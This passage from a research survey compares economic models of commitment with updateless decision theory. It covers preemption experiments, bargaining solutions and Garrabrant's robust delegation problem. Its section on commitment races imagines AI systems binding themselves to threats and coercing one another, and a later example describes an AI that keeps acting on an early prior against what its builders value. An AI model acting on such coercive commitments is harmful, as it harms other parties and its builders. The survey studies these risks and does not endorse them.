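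In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied that this result depends on ruling out randomisation. In another equilibrium of the same game, the leader produces a lot 99 per cent of the time. A signal that it produced the standard amount is then equally likely to be true or false, and the follower responds to that signal by producing little about half the time. At that rate, the leader gains nothing by producing the standard amount more often. The leader expects 4.78 marks, almost as much as with perfect observation.

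Experienced players behaved much more as van Damme and Hurkens predicted. With 1 per cent noise, 13 of 20 leaders produced a lot in the first round and 19 did so in the fifth. With 10 per cent noise, most leaders began with the standard amount, but in a longer session 9 of 11 were producing a lot by the end. Followers mostly believed the signal. When it indicated high output, they cut back in 196 of 212 cases.

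A more practical threat to commitment is that observing the leader's move may take effort. A follower who is sure what the leader has done has no reason to make even a small effort to check, and a leader who knows that nobody will check has no reason to keep the commitment. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that this removes the value of commitment in many standard games, but that the value returns if players are not fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds an equilibrium that preserves the full value when the follower can choose how precisely to observe the leader's move.

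### Followers who retaliate

Even a commitment that everyone sees will fail if the follower refuses to give way. In *To commit or not to commit*, Huck, Müller and Normann (1999) let pairs of students choose both their output and when to fix it, in a market without demand shocks. In theory, one firm should commit to 12 units and earn 72, while the other waits, produces 6 and earns 36. If both produced 8, each would earn 64.

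The predicted outcome occurred in only about 5 per cent of cases. Followers increasingly punished greedy leaders and rewarded restrained ones. By the second half of the experiment, followers typically responded to an output of 12 units by producing about 10 instead of 6. This cut the follower's profit from 36 to 20 and the leader's from 72 to 24. Students who committed to 12 units earned 33 on average, compared with 59 for those who committed to 8 and 54 for those who waited.

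Resentment may not be the whole explanation, because a model in which players think only a few steps ahead and sometimes make mistakes can also reproduce the main features of such data (Carvalho and Santos-Pinto, 2013). *Endogenous timing in duopoly* (Fonseca, Müller and Normann, 2006) describes a related experiment in which students, playing the role of firms, announced when they would produce before choosing how much. Theory predicted that both firms would produce early, but the students behaved more as if they wanted to match each other's timing.

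Followers were much more obedient in Huck and Müller's experiment, perhaps because the experimenters assigned the roles and no outcome gave both players the same amount. A planner who hopes to gain by committing first therefore needs to know whether the other side will do the best it can from a bad position or accept a loss to punish the planner for creating it.

### Rivals who move too early

When several parties can choose when to commit, each may commit earlier to stop the others from doing so first. Suppose two firms can adopt a machine that gets cheaper every year. The first to adopt earns 4, 6, 8 or 10 in total if it does so in year 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the second always earns 5. A firm with no rival would wait until year 4. But a firm that expects its rival to adopt in year 4 will adopt in year 3, and the rival will respond by planning to adopt in year 2. Neither adopts in year 1, because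 the first firm would then earn only 4, less than the 5 it could earn by adopting second.

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) shows that with two firms, this threat continues until leading is worth no more than following. In the example, if the firms could adopt at any moment, the first would do so between years 1 and 2, and both would earn 5. *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (Steg, 2016) confirms that this happens as the intervals between possible moves shrink.

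The firms can avoid a race to adopt first if the gain from moving first is small enough. Suppose a firm would earn 10 by adopting first in year 4, and each would earn 11 if they adopted together in year 6. Neither then has a reason to adopt first, so waiting together is also an equilibrium. If adopting together earned each firm only 9, either would adopt in year 4 instead, so waiting together would not be an equilibrium.

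Competition can therefore destroy much of the value of waiting. *Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2008) measured this effect in an experiment with 72 students. Each could pay a private cost of between 50 and 80 to invest in a project whose value moved at random and that might vanish at any time. In theory, a student with a cost of 50 and no rivals should wait until the project is worth about 75 or 90, depending on how the value moves. With two rivals, the same student should invest at 60 or below.

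People invested at a median value of about 80 or 87 when they were alone, but only 66 or 67 when they had rivals. The way the value moved clearly affected people investing alone but not those with rivals, for whom the fear of losing the project outweighed it. The person with the lowest cost got the project about 80 per cent of the time, so competition still tended to select the most efficient investor.

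### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents that can predict one another may face a more dangerous form of the same pressure. The argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will give in to a credible threat unless its reputation matters enough. It therefore lacks the stubbornness that protected the student followers, and whoever commits first can largely control it.

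Whether an agent commits "first" depends on which commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses, not on clock time, and it may learn of a commitment by predicting it. If others can follow an agent's reasoning, it cannot bluff, and while it thinks, it might discover another agent's commitment and feel compelled to adapt. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so Kokotajlo expects strong incentives to do it as soon as possible.

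The two firms lose 8 per cent of their profits by moving early, but agents that commit to punish each other could lose far more. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to resist bullying and later discover that they define it differently. Suppose two such systems, A and B, can each gain up to 10 from a deal, and every unit that A gets above 5 costs B two units. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains, gives A 5 and B 10. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, gives both 6.67. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, each regards the other's demand as bullying and they fight.

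One objection is that capable agents would foresee this and commit to something better. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes them to commit before they have thought enough to foresee it, even though they would all benefit from learning more first. To the objection that ruinous threats are rare among people, Kokotajlo answers that software could bind itself more easily and credibly than a person can, and might be harder to retaliate against. These replies show that a race is possible. How likely it is depends on how well such agents can predict one another and how readily they give in, which nobody has measured. Kokotajlo is also unsure how serious the problem is.

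### Ways to defuse a race

A conditional commitment would solve the two firms' problem. Suppose each can publicly bind itself to wait if its rival signs the same promise, and to move early otherwise. If both sign, each expects 12.11. A firm that signs alone does as well as if it had moved early without signing, so it risks nothing by signing.

This works because both firms prefer the same alternative. If A and B disagree about what is fair, they can instead race to set the terms of the conditional commitment. A required delay before commitments become binding would let them notice a clash in time, but each would still want the other to back down.

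Another approach makes the clash less harmful. In 2021, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements for people who delegate a game to representatives. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves nobody worse off, however the representatives would have played the original game. For example, A and B might agree that their representatives will bargain exactly as before, but that if the talks fail, each side will get 2 instead of fighting and getting nothing. They do not have to agree on what is fair or how likely a fight is.

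The guarantee holds only if the representatives bargain as before. Suppose a deal is worth 6 to A on average and talks fail 10 per cent of the time. The change raises A's expected gain from 5.4 to 5.6. But if the milder consequences of failure make both sides more stubborn and talks fail 20 per cent of the time, the gain falls to 5.2. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements in April 2026.

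In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin address the danger of committing before thinking of everything that matters. Their agent commits early, but if it later conceives of a new possibility, it switches to the policy it should have chosen at the start in light of that possibility. This makes a hasty commitment less harmful, although a rival may exploit the agent's willingness to switch, as a version of Chicken with an unforeseen opponent shows. They also note that a policy that never changes may be easier for others to predict, which would make it a more effective commitment. An agent in a race to commit could therefore have a reason to give up its open-mindedness.

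## When should an updateless agent fix its policy?

A race gives agents a reason to fix their policies early, but an updateless agent has to choose when to fix its policy even if it has no rivals. It will be relying on crude beliefs if it does so too early, and it will refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging if it waits too long. Most of the work on this question is in forum posts, and many of the proofs are only sketches.

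### From the earliest prior

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai asks readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code and a string of data containing all its memories and sensory input, and it must choose an output.

Let π* be the agent's policy and u its utility, with all expectations taken under the prior. Dai's first version handles one observation, o, at a time and picks the action a that maximises

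E[u | π*(o) = a].

A second version, from 2010, picks the whole policy π at once to maximise

E[u | π* = π].

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) illustrates the difference with an agent that presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, learns that this is its second turn and presses again. It wins $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. Under the first version, an agent that thinks the other press was green with probability q compares the expected winnings from green, 10q, with those from red, 5(1 − q), so it presses red if q is below one third. Under the second version, the agent compares complete policies and presses green both times.

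The main argument for using the earliest prior is that an agent that uses it will never want to replace its own way of deciding. Demski and colleagues prove this for the second version, assuming that payoffs depend only on the agent's outward behaviour and not on the thinking behind it. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same behaviour without the rewriting, so the agent expects the same utility from both. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes every choice in a single huge calculation and never has to trust a later decision that it cannot yet predict. Their theorem for the first version allows for such trust, but it assumes that the agent can tell how good a later choice will be before knowing what that choice is.

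*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* advises people to commit now to whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. They lose little by starting late, because nobody was predicting their earlier selves closely enough for the delay to matter.

The essay also accepts that following this advice can mean knowingly choosing death, in a case adapted from the philosopher William MacAskill. A predictor that errs once in 10²⁴ predictions has put a bomb in the left of two transparent boxes if it expects the agent, on seeing a bomb there, to take the right box. Taking the right box means hours of cleaning. Judged in advance, taking the left box is the better policy unless dying is more than 10²⁴ times as bad as cleaning, because the left box will almost certainly be empty. If an agent with this policy does see a bomb, it takes the left box and dies. Critics regard this as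 a refutation of the advice, but the essay replies that the agent chose a good policy and was extremely unlucky.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose earlier work prompted Dai's theory, defended the theory in 2024 against a critique by the researcher Martín Soto. He argued that learning means reacting to new information as one's past self would have wanted, so an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant. This argument does not help an agent whose past self had bad beliefs, because what that self would have wanted depends on those beliefs.

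### What a bad prior can do

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a world of lizards who reward anyone whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings, as the second predictor does in the earlier example. If the agent's prior gives this world a 1 per cent chance and the reward is 500,000 dollars, the expected value under that prior is 5,000 dollars for refusing and about 4,900 dollars for paying. The agent therefore refuses even when it is certain it is on Earth. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, but a broad prior will contain many strange worlds like this one.

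In a second example, the predictor returns every week forever, always using the same coin toss. If paying 100 dollars was right the first time, it is right every time, and an agent that lost the toss will pay for the rest of its life. Demski expects even people who accept this to hesitate if the predictor uses a digit of π instead of a coin, because the outcome in which the agent wins is then mathematically impossible.

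Demski considers a rule for such cases called Eventual Learning. At date t, the agent ranks policies by its beliefs at an earlier date, which also moves forward without limit as t increases. The agent pays the weekly predictor for a while and then stops. The obvious objection is that an agent that foresees this change will want to rewrite itself to prevent it. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved that a fully updateless agent would avoid rewriting itself either. The 2025 theorems weaken that reply, but they show only that the agent would keep its policy, which isn't evidence that the prior behind it was good.

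### Thinking first, but not for too long

An agent with limited computing power also starts with poor beliefs about mathematics. Demski works with logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before proving them. It works like a market in which simple programs bet on claims, and the prices become more sensible the longer the market runs. Early prices can be almost anything, so Demski and colleagues call such an agent's prior "terrible".

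In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017), the market runs for a while before the agent chooses a policy. For decision n, the agent picks its policy at an earlier stage of reasoning, f(n). The policy is a program that takes the beliefs the agent will hold at stage n and returns an action. The agent can therefore use everything it knows by stage n, but its beliefs at stage f(n) determine how it uses that knowledge.

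Suppose the agent needs 100 stages of reasoning before it can choose sensible policies, and a predictor offers a mugging based on a digit of π that takes 500 stages to compute. If f(n) is the square root of n, the agent chooses sensibly from decision 10,000 onwards. From decision 250,000 onwards, it also knows the digit when it chooses its policy, so it refuses to pay if the digit has gone against it. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, the agent does not choose sensibly until decision 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰, and does not know the digit until decision 2⁵⁰⁰. A slower-growing f keeps more of the strategic benefits but leaves bad policies in force for longer.

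Demski regards this as a real trade-off, offers no principled way to choose f, and calls the method "a dirty trick". One reader suggested adding another layer, so that beliefs at stage f(f(n)) determine how the agent chooses at stage f(n). This protects the agent from more unwanted knowledge but makes it rely on even cruder beliefs. If f is the logarithm and there are a million stages, the first choice would move from about stage 20 to about stage 4.

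Choosing early also makes an agent easier to predict, which can help it. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has less computing power than the agent. An agent that first works out what the predictor has done will take both boxes, and the predictor, expecting this, leaves the closed box empty. If the agent chooses its policy early enough for the predictor to reproduce the choice, it can adopt a policy of taking only the closed box, and the predictor will fill that box.

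No choice of f solves every problem. In one problem, a troll blows up a bridge whenever the agent crosses it only as an experiment. Demski's proof sketch, which one reader doubted, concludes that the agent will eventually find an argument against ever crossing. A slower-growing f only delays this, because f(n) still eventually reaches the stage at which the agent finds the argument.

### Revising the policy when new possibilities appear

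The open-minded agent of Macé and colleagues fixes its policy early but revises it when it conceives of something new. In their example, the agent, Alice, plays Chicken against an opponent that moves first and can predict her policy. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the opponent swerves, −1 if she swerves after the opponent dares, and −10 if both dare. A normal opponent swerves if it predicts that Alice would answer a dare with a dare. A crazy opponent always dares.

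Let p be the prior probability that the opponent is crazy. If Alice's policy is always to dare, she gets 0 against a normal opponent and −10 against a crazy one, which averages −10p. If her policy is to swerve when the opponent dares, both kinds will dare and she will get −1. So she should always dare if p is below 1/10 and choose the swerving policy if p is above 1/10.

Now suppose Alice has never thought of crazy opponents and has a policy of always daring. She expects her opponent to swerve, but it dares, and she realizes it might be crazy. A closed-minded agent would keep its policy, while an open-minded one would ask what probability it should have given to crazy opponents at the start, then switch to the policy that is best by that revised prior and consistent with what it has already done. If Alice decides that p should have been 0.2, always daring was worth −2, so she swerves.

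If she decides that p should have been 0.05, always daring was worth −0.5 and she still dares, even though they will crash. The opponent must be crazy, because a normal one would have swerved. An ordinary learner would swerve in both cases. Open-mindedness thus changes the prior Alice uses to rank policies, but does not let her drop a policy just because it has turned out badly.

A normal opponent can exploit this. If p is 0.2, it can predict that daring will make Alice think of crazy opponents and give way, so it dares and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues accept this because Alice would have chosen the same policy if she had known about crazy opponents from the beginning. Under her revised prior, giving way loses 1 against the 80 per cent of opponents who are normal and saves 9 against the 20 per cent who are crazy, for an average gain of 1. They reject the idea of an agent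 that ignores a new possibility whenever responding to it would let others exploit the agent, because such an agent would always dare in this game.

The result depends on what probability Alice should have given to a possibility she had not imagined. Treating both kinds of opponent as equally likely would put p at one half. Another rule keeps the relative odds of the old possibilities fixed, so if Alice thought patient opponents twice as likely as hasty ones, she still does. That rule does not determine how likely the new possibility is, and its critics point out that becoming aware of a new possibility may also be evidence about the old ones. Macé and colleagues do not settle this question. They add that an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded if revising its policy took too much computation, or if it expected to acquire beliefs or preferences that it now rejects.

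Daniel Kokotajlo objected that revisable priors restart the race. An agent that knows others will revise their priors can commit to some strange threat so that they conceive of it and give in. The reply was that this is no worse than if everyone had known of such threats from the start, and that open-minded agents can at least safely think further before acting. That is correct, but agents that knew of every possible threat from the start would also have reason to race, so open-mindedness can prevent hasty mistakes without ending the race. Kokotajlo thought it plausible that revised priors are harder to change than ordinary beliefs, which would slow the race.

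### When the prior itself is in doubt

An agent may also be unsure which prior it should have. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* imagines people building a powerful AI that will follow UDT with their own prior. They have narrowed that prior to two candidates, and the AI could find out which is right. They would want it to find out and then use the right one, even if a policy based on even odds between the two looked better in advance. Demski argues that everyone is in this AI's position, since nobody knows exactly which prior they endorse.

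*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) makes this a concrete proposal. Suppose an AI's builders know that people value either puppies or rainbows, with equal odds, and that the AI will learn which within seconds. Filling the world with what people value is worth 90 if they value puppies and 100 if they value rainbows. The values may also be "nosy", meaning that people who value rainbows care as much about the rainbows the AI would have made if people had valued puppies as about the rainbows it actually makes.

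| Policy | Expected value with ordinary values | Expected value with nosy values |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever people value | 95 | 95 |

An updateless AI with ordinary values learns what people want and provides it, but one with nosy values makes rainbows even after discovering that people want puppies.

Demski's solution treats the two hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they fail to agree, the AI does what an ordinary learner would do, and any agreement must maximise the product of their gains over this fallback. In the nosy case, every change that helps one hypothesis hurts the other, so no agreement improves on the fallback and the AI makes whatever people value. It gives up 5 in expected value, as measured by its original prior, to ensure that it never completely ignores the true hypothesis.

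The same approach limits payments to the weekly predictor. Suppose the predictor will come five times and the agent starts with 500 dollars. The agent maximises the product of its final wealth on heads and its final wealth on tails by paying twice, which leaves it with 300 dollars if the coin lands one way and 20,500 if it lands the other. A third payment would cut the smaller sum by a third and raise the larger by slightly less than half, so the product would fall.

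One reader objected that if the values are nosy, making rainbows is correct because rainbows are cheaper. Demski answers that the builders want to satisfy their true values, not an average over their guesses. But if people turn out to love rainbows, the negotiated policy is worse than always making rainbows, so the case for it depends on wanting a guarantee more than a high average. Demski also acknowledges that the method works badly when two hypotheses about the values are exactly opposed. No policy can then produce a gain under both, so the product of gains is zero and the method cannot rank a good agreement above the fallback.

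### Updating on computations but not on observations

One of Soto's readers proposed that the agent be updateless about what it observes but update on anything it works out by thinking. It would then never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, which should stop races from escalating. It would still pay in a mugging that used a real coin, but not in one that used a digit of π it had computed. The reader doubted that muggings of the second kind are common and thought the agent could often make a separate commitment to cover them.

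Soto raised three objections. Philosophers since Quine have doubted that anyone can separate facts known by reasoning from facts known by observation, although Soto allowed that this might not matter in practice. Other agents may refuse to follow the rule if they can gain by committing before they think. Finally, an agent that makes a separate commitment must do so before it has thought much, so the commitment may be bad.

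*Doubts about Updatelessness* offers some support for the reader's proposal. To run a mugging on a digit of π, the predictor must work out what the agent would do if the digit were different. But the agent may compute the digit in many ways, including by encrypted calculation or random simulation, and the predictor would have to falsify all of them consistently. If it falsifies only the calculations it notices, it may pay one agent and not another because they calculate differently, even though both would pay if asked. An agent has little reason to arrange its whole way of thinking around such a test.

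### What the predictor holds fixed

The same post gives a more precise rule for observations. Suppose a mugging pays 2 dollars on a win if the agent would give up 1 dollar on a loss. Beforehand, the agent can look at a signal that is equally likely to be good or bad. The chance of a win is 75 per cent after a good signal and 25 per cent after a bad one. An agent that always pays when it loses expects to gain 50 cents. An agent that pays on a loss only if the signal was good expects 62.5 cents, so the agent should look at the signal before choosing its policy.

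An agent can safely learn a signal before choosing its policy only if the predictor, when it imagines the other result of the coin toss, imagines the agent seeing the same signal. More generally, Good's theorem, applied to policies instead of acts, implies that free information cannot hurt as long as the predictor holds it fixed. An agent should therefore learn all such information before choosing its policy.

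Demski and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. The agent sees some practice tosses and then faces a mugging that costs 10 dollars on heads and pays 100 on tails. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw, the agent should pay when its estimated chance of heads is below 10/11. After ten heads in ten practice tosses, that estimate is 11/12, so the agent should refuse. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of what it saw.

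The right moment to fix a policy can therefore vary between predictors and, for the same predictor, between facts. Letting it vary is better than choosing a single date, but it requires the agent to know how the predictor reasons. Demski and colleagues would like an agent with limited computing power to apply the same principle to its calculations, which would reduce the harm from its terrible prior. They do not yet know how to define an "observation" for an agent that changes its mind just by thinking.

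### How long an early mistake lasts

UDT1.01, a version of updateless decision theory published in a series of posts in 2024, provides a way to tell whether an agent will outgrow a foolish early policy. It is meant for agents that cannot compute a complete policy. With two possible observations and two actions at each of ten steps, an agent could face any of 1,023 situations and has about 10³⁰⁸ policies to compare. UDT1.01 simplifies the problem by assuming that changing the action in one situation affects the probability of each observation by an amount that does not depend on what the agent does in other situations.

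We can then define a situation's influence as how much changing the agent's action there would change the probability of what happens at the start, through other agents' predictions. An agent in that situation can compare this influence with the situation's prior probability. Suppose the stakes now and at the start are equal, and the situation had a 1 per cent chance of arising. If its influence is 3 per cent, the agent should choose the action that makes a good outcome at the start more likely, as its early self would have wanted. If its influence is only 0.1 per cent, the agent should do what is best in its present situation.

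Suppose also that the influences of all situations add up to no more than 1. The agent defers to its early self only where influence exceeds probability, so the probabilities of those situations add up to less than 1. The agent therefore defers less than once on average, however long it lives. Without this limit on influence, early mistakes can last much longer. For example, a prior may include a world that rewards one exact policy and harshly punishes any departure from it. Every situation then has a large influence on the start, and no amount of evidence will stop the agent from deferring. The lizards similarly keep an agent deferring to its early self even when it is certain it lives on Earth.

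UDT1.01 also specifies which past self to defer to. The agent uses its current beliefs to evaluate an action's effects on the future, but evaluates effects on a branch that did not happen using the beliefs of its most recent self that did not yet know which branch would happen and could still have committed to an action. It defers to that self because later selves no longer care about the other branch, and earlier ones would have preferred to leave the decision to a better-informed successor. However, the agent may have to commit earlier than it would otherwise want to if an opponent can see a commitment made today but cannot predict what the agent will choose tomorrow.

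### Whether any general rule exists

Soto doubts that any rule for when to fix a policy can work for every agent. In a reply to Yudkowsky, Soto wrote that the issue is whether to let an action depend on a piece of information, not whether to learn it. In Chicken, an agent that dares only when its opponent does not will avoid every crash, but an opponent that knows this will always dare. Learning everything first and then deciding what to use does not avoid the problem. An opponent can exploit that decision unless it is independent of what the agent has learned, in which case the agent has fixed a policy in advance. How much an agent should let its actions depend on information therefore varies with its prior over the opponents it will meet.

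Another reader suggested that agents could discourage bullying by sometimes refusing to give way. If a bully gains 1 when its victim swerves and loses 10 in a crash, bullying becomes unprofitable when the victim refuses to swerve slightly more than one time in eleven. Soto replied that a bully might commit to punishing agents whose idea of fairness differs from its own. Yudkowsky expects very capable agents to solve these problems. Soto compares the task to beating a copy of oneself at Go, which does not get easier as one improves, and thinks it less than 50 per cent likely that most superintelligent systems will settle on the same degree of updatelessness. That estimate is a judgement, but Soto's argument explains why each proposal above needs an input from outside the theory, such as a choice of f, a revised prior or a model of the predictor.

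Philosophers who favour sophisticated choice, which Strotz called consistent planning, do not think an agent needs to defer to its past self. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do later and plans around that. It refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging without abandoning any plan, because it never planned to pay. Dai pointed out that before the coin toss, such an agent would still gain by turning itself into one that pays. In the original example, the change is worth 4,950 dollars. A sophisticated agent that can rewrite itself therefore also has to decide how early to do so.

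## How far the economic results apply to updateless agents

The planners in the economic models give up some flexibility to gain commitment. An ideal updateless agent loses nothing by committing to a policy, judged by its own prior, as long as payoffs depend only on what it does. The agent compares every map from observations to acts, and one of those maps is to wait, learn the facts and then do what looks best. If waiting were best, the agent would choose that policy.

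The trade-off between commitment and flexibility returns if the agent can't compute the whole map from observations to actions, hasn't conceived of some possibilities, or doubts its prior. Fixing the map early loses nothing when judged by the prior, but that is little reassurance to an agent that doubts the prior.

Hill (2013) argues that dynamic consistency, the requirement that a person's preferences over plans match their preferences when the time comes, applies only to contingencies the person had imagined. By this standard, an agent that changes course when it meets a possibility it never imagined is not inconsistent, because it had no plan for that case. But a policy can cover such cases by accident. "Always dare", in the earlier game of Chicken, applies to crazy opponents even if the agent has never thought of them.

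### Matching the elements

| Economic model | Updateless agent | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Early self, with its prior | The early self may be much less capable than the later one |
| Private information | What the agent later observes or computes | The early self might not understand it even if told |
| Known distribution of needs | Prior over what the agent will learn | The prior may be foolish or incomplete |
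| Bias | Gap between the best act by the prior and the best act by current evidence | Both selves have the same values |
| Enforcement | Self-modification | It changes how the later self chooses, so incentives matter less |
| Cap | Limit on which information may guide an act | Every act remains available |

The economic idea of bias applies especially poorly to updateless agents. The saver's later self gives the future less weight than the planner does, whereas the updateless agent's later self wants to refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging only because of what it has seen. Calling that later self biased assumes that the prior is the right standpoint, but if the prior was unreasonable, the planner is the one in error.

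The disagreement between an updateless agent's two selves also has no fixed direction. In the budget example, a cap helps because the official always wants to spend more than the legislature does. The agent's two selves agree about umbrellas and most other things that nobody is trying to predict. Where they disagree, paying may be better according to the prior, or refusing may be better if the agent expected to meet a predictor that rewards refusers, so no single limit on the agent's acts would deal with both cases.

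*Dynamic (In)Consistency and the Value of Information* (Jakobsen, 2017) studies a person who ranks sources of information, knowing that somebody else will use the information to choose from a menu. The two people may differ in their preferences, their beliefs or both. This fits a later self that rejects its earlier prior, but not counterfactual mugging. In this model, if the two people had the same preferences and beliefs, each would choose as the other wished, and free information could not hurt. The two selves in counterfactual mugging start from the same prior and want the same things, yet they disagree because only the early one counts the branch that did not happen.

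Self-modification, where it works, is more powerful than enforcement by a bank because it leaves the later self with no reason to misreport what it knows. The results on caps, floors and penalties therefore apply mainly to agents, such as most people, that can restrict their later choices but can't redesign their later selves.

The planner in *Commitment vs Flexibility* can calculate the best savings floor because it knows how the saver's needs are distributed. To plan equally well, an updateless agent would have to assign sensible probabilities to the results of its own future reasoning, including discoveries it cannot yet describe.

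### Restricting information instead of acts

An updateless agent keeps all its options but does not let certain facts affect its choice among them. The closest economic work is on strategic ignorance, in which people control their later behaviour by limiting what they know. *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) models a person with time-inconsistent preferences who may consume something harmful. The person can learn how harmful it is at no cost, but sometimes chooses to stop learning. The survey *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) illustrates this with non-smokers who overestimate the health risks of cigarettes and may avoid the true figures for fear of starting to smoke.

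Suppose smoking brings immediate pleasure worth 40 and later harm of either 60 or 120, with equal odds. When choosing, the person gives later harm only half its proper weight. Without more information, the expected harm of 90 counts as 45, so the person abstains. If they learned the harm was 60, it would count as 30 and they would smoke, for a loss of 20 by the planner's standard. If they learned it was 120, they would still abstain. Learning the harm before choosing therefore leaves the person worse off by 10 on average.

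But suppose the harm is equally likely to be 10, 60 or 200. The average is still 90, so an uninformed person still abstains. Learning the harm gains the person 30 if it is 10, because smoking is worthwhile, and loses 20 if it is 60. The average gain is about 3, so the person should find out. Staying uninformed involves the same trade-off between commitment and flexibility as a locked account.

Some people do seem to use ignorance this way. Golman and colleagues describe an experiment by Huck, Szech and Wenner in which people earned either 1 euro or 10 cents for each tedious task they did. When they could choose whether to learn their rate before starting, 32 per cent chose not to. This group did as much work as people who knew they had the high rate and more than people who knew they had the low one. They may have been more diligent to begin with, though many said they had wanted to avoid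 being discouraged by a low rate or pressured by a high one.

Golman and colleagues also give an example, based on a 1988 paper by Peter Wakker, of avoiding information for a reason other than temptation or motivation. A gambler wants to bet on a baseball team to win two games in a row, but suspects that after a win in the first game he would rather keep the money than risk it on the second. He therefore avoids watching the first game until it is too late to change the bet. His tastes stay the same, but they violate expected utility theory, so news of a win can change what he wants to do next. This example is closer to counterfactual mugging than the smoking example is, because learning which branch he is in changes his mind. An updateless agent could watch the first game and keep the bet.

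People often have to avoid learning a fact to stop it from influencing a decision, so they can't use it for anything else. Trying to forget it afterwards may be worse. Bénabou and Tirole (2001) point out in *Self-Knowledge and Self-Regulation* that someone who tends to forget bad news can't fully trust their memory of good news, and may end up worse off than if they had always faced the truth. An updateless agent would have neither problem. It could use a digit of π to answer an exam question and still pay a predictor whose mugging depended on the same digit.

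Ignorance may still be a better way to influence others than disregarding information, because others can sometimes see that an agent has not looked at something but can't easily tell that it will disregard what it saw. *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design* (Taneva and Wiseman, 2025) studies games in which players can publicly refuse to view private signals. If a designer chooses the signals without accounting for refusals, the outcome may be very different from the one intended, even when the designer only wants to maximise the players' payoffs.

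The comparison with strategic ignorance also has a limit. Carrillo and Mariotti found that all of a person's successive selves do better when the person stops learning early than when they learn everything, but the self that pays the predictor after seeing heads loses 100 dollars, and no later self gets anything in return.

### Delegating to a successor it cannot understand

An agent that already knows all of logic and mathematics, and learns only by observation, starts out as capable as it will ever be. It can therefore choose a complete policy at the outset for its later selves to follow. Scott Garrabrant (2017), in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, calls this kind of updatelessness easy. It is hard for an agent that also learns by reasoning, because its later selves will be smarter than it is. The agent can't write down a response to everything they might prove,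 so it has to choose a complicated program for them to run, which hands control to a more powerful agent that it does not understand.

Garrabrant treats this as an example of robust delegation, the problem of how a limited agent can direct a more powerful one. The limited agent starts out in control because it designs the other, but it may later lose control. In most applications, the designer is a person and the more powerful agent is an AI. Garrabrant argues that an agent needs a single centre of control over its early and later selves to keep them from ever disagreeing. This centre has to be simple enough for the early self to follow, and the later self has to keep serving it with all the ability it has gained.

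The legislature in the delegation models has an easier task than Garrabrant's early self, because it can work out how the official will respond to any cap, while the early self may have no comparable knowledge of its successor.

Researchers first studied this kind of trust in agents that had to prove their actions would meet some standard. Demski and colleagues recount that Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle to that approach. The theorem implies that a consistent mathematical system cannot prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. An agent that acts only on proofs therefore has difficulty approving a successor that relies on the same kind of proof. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that agents that reason with probabilities avoid this problem, but he did not prove that such agents would keep their way of deciding.

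Demski and colleagues have since proved results of that kind, but they assume that an agent can judge a later choice in advance. That assumption is hardest to defend when the successor is much smarter than the agent. An early self could still trust a successor with a good record, as patients trust doctors whose reasoning they can't follow. But a good record in ordinary decisions would be evidence only of competence, not of whether the successor will make a sacrifice for the sake of a branch it knows did not happen.

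### An illustration of the best time

A formula can show how the benefits of fixing a policy early might balance the errors. What follows is an original illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. Suppose an agent that fixes its policy at time t gains ge^(−ht) from the way others respond. The gain would be g at the start, and it shrinks at rate h as opportunities pass. Relying on the beliefs it has at time t costs the agent ve^(−kt) in errors, which start at v and shrink at rate k as it learns. The net value is

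ge^(−ht) − ve^(−kt).

The agent should wait as long as the cost of errors is falling faster than the strategic gain. If k exceeds h and kv exceeds hg, the best time is when the two are falling equally fast:

t = ln(kv/hg)/(k − h).

With v = 4, g = 1, k = 0.5 and h = 0.1, this is about 7.5.

| Time of fixing | Strategic gain | Cost of errors | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | −3.00 |
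| 2.5 | 0.78 | 1.15 | −0.37 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 7.5 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.34 |

An agent that never fixes a policy gets zero, so fixing one before about time 3.5 is worse than never doing it. With these numbers, fixing the policy 2.5 units too early loses 0.10, while fixing it 2.5 units too late loses only 0.04.

If the agent learns faster than its opportunities disappear (k > h) but kv < hg, it should fix its policy at once, because errors matter too little to justify waiting. If it learns more slowly (k < h), it should fix its policy at once if g > v, and never if g < v.

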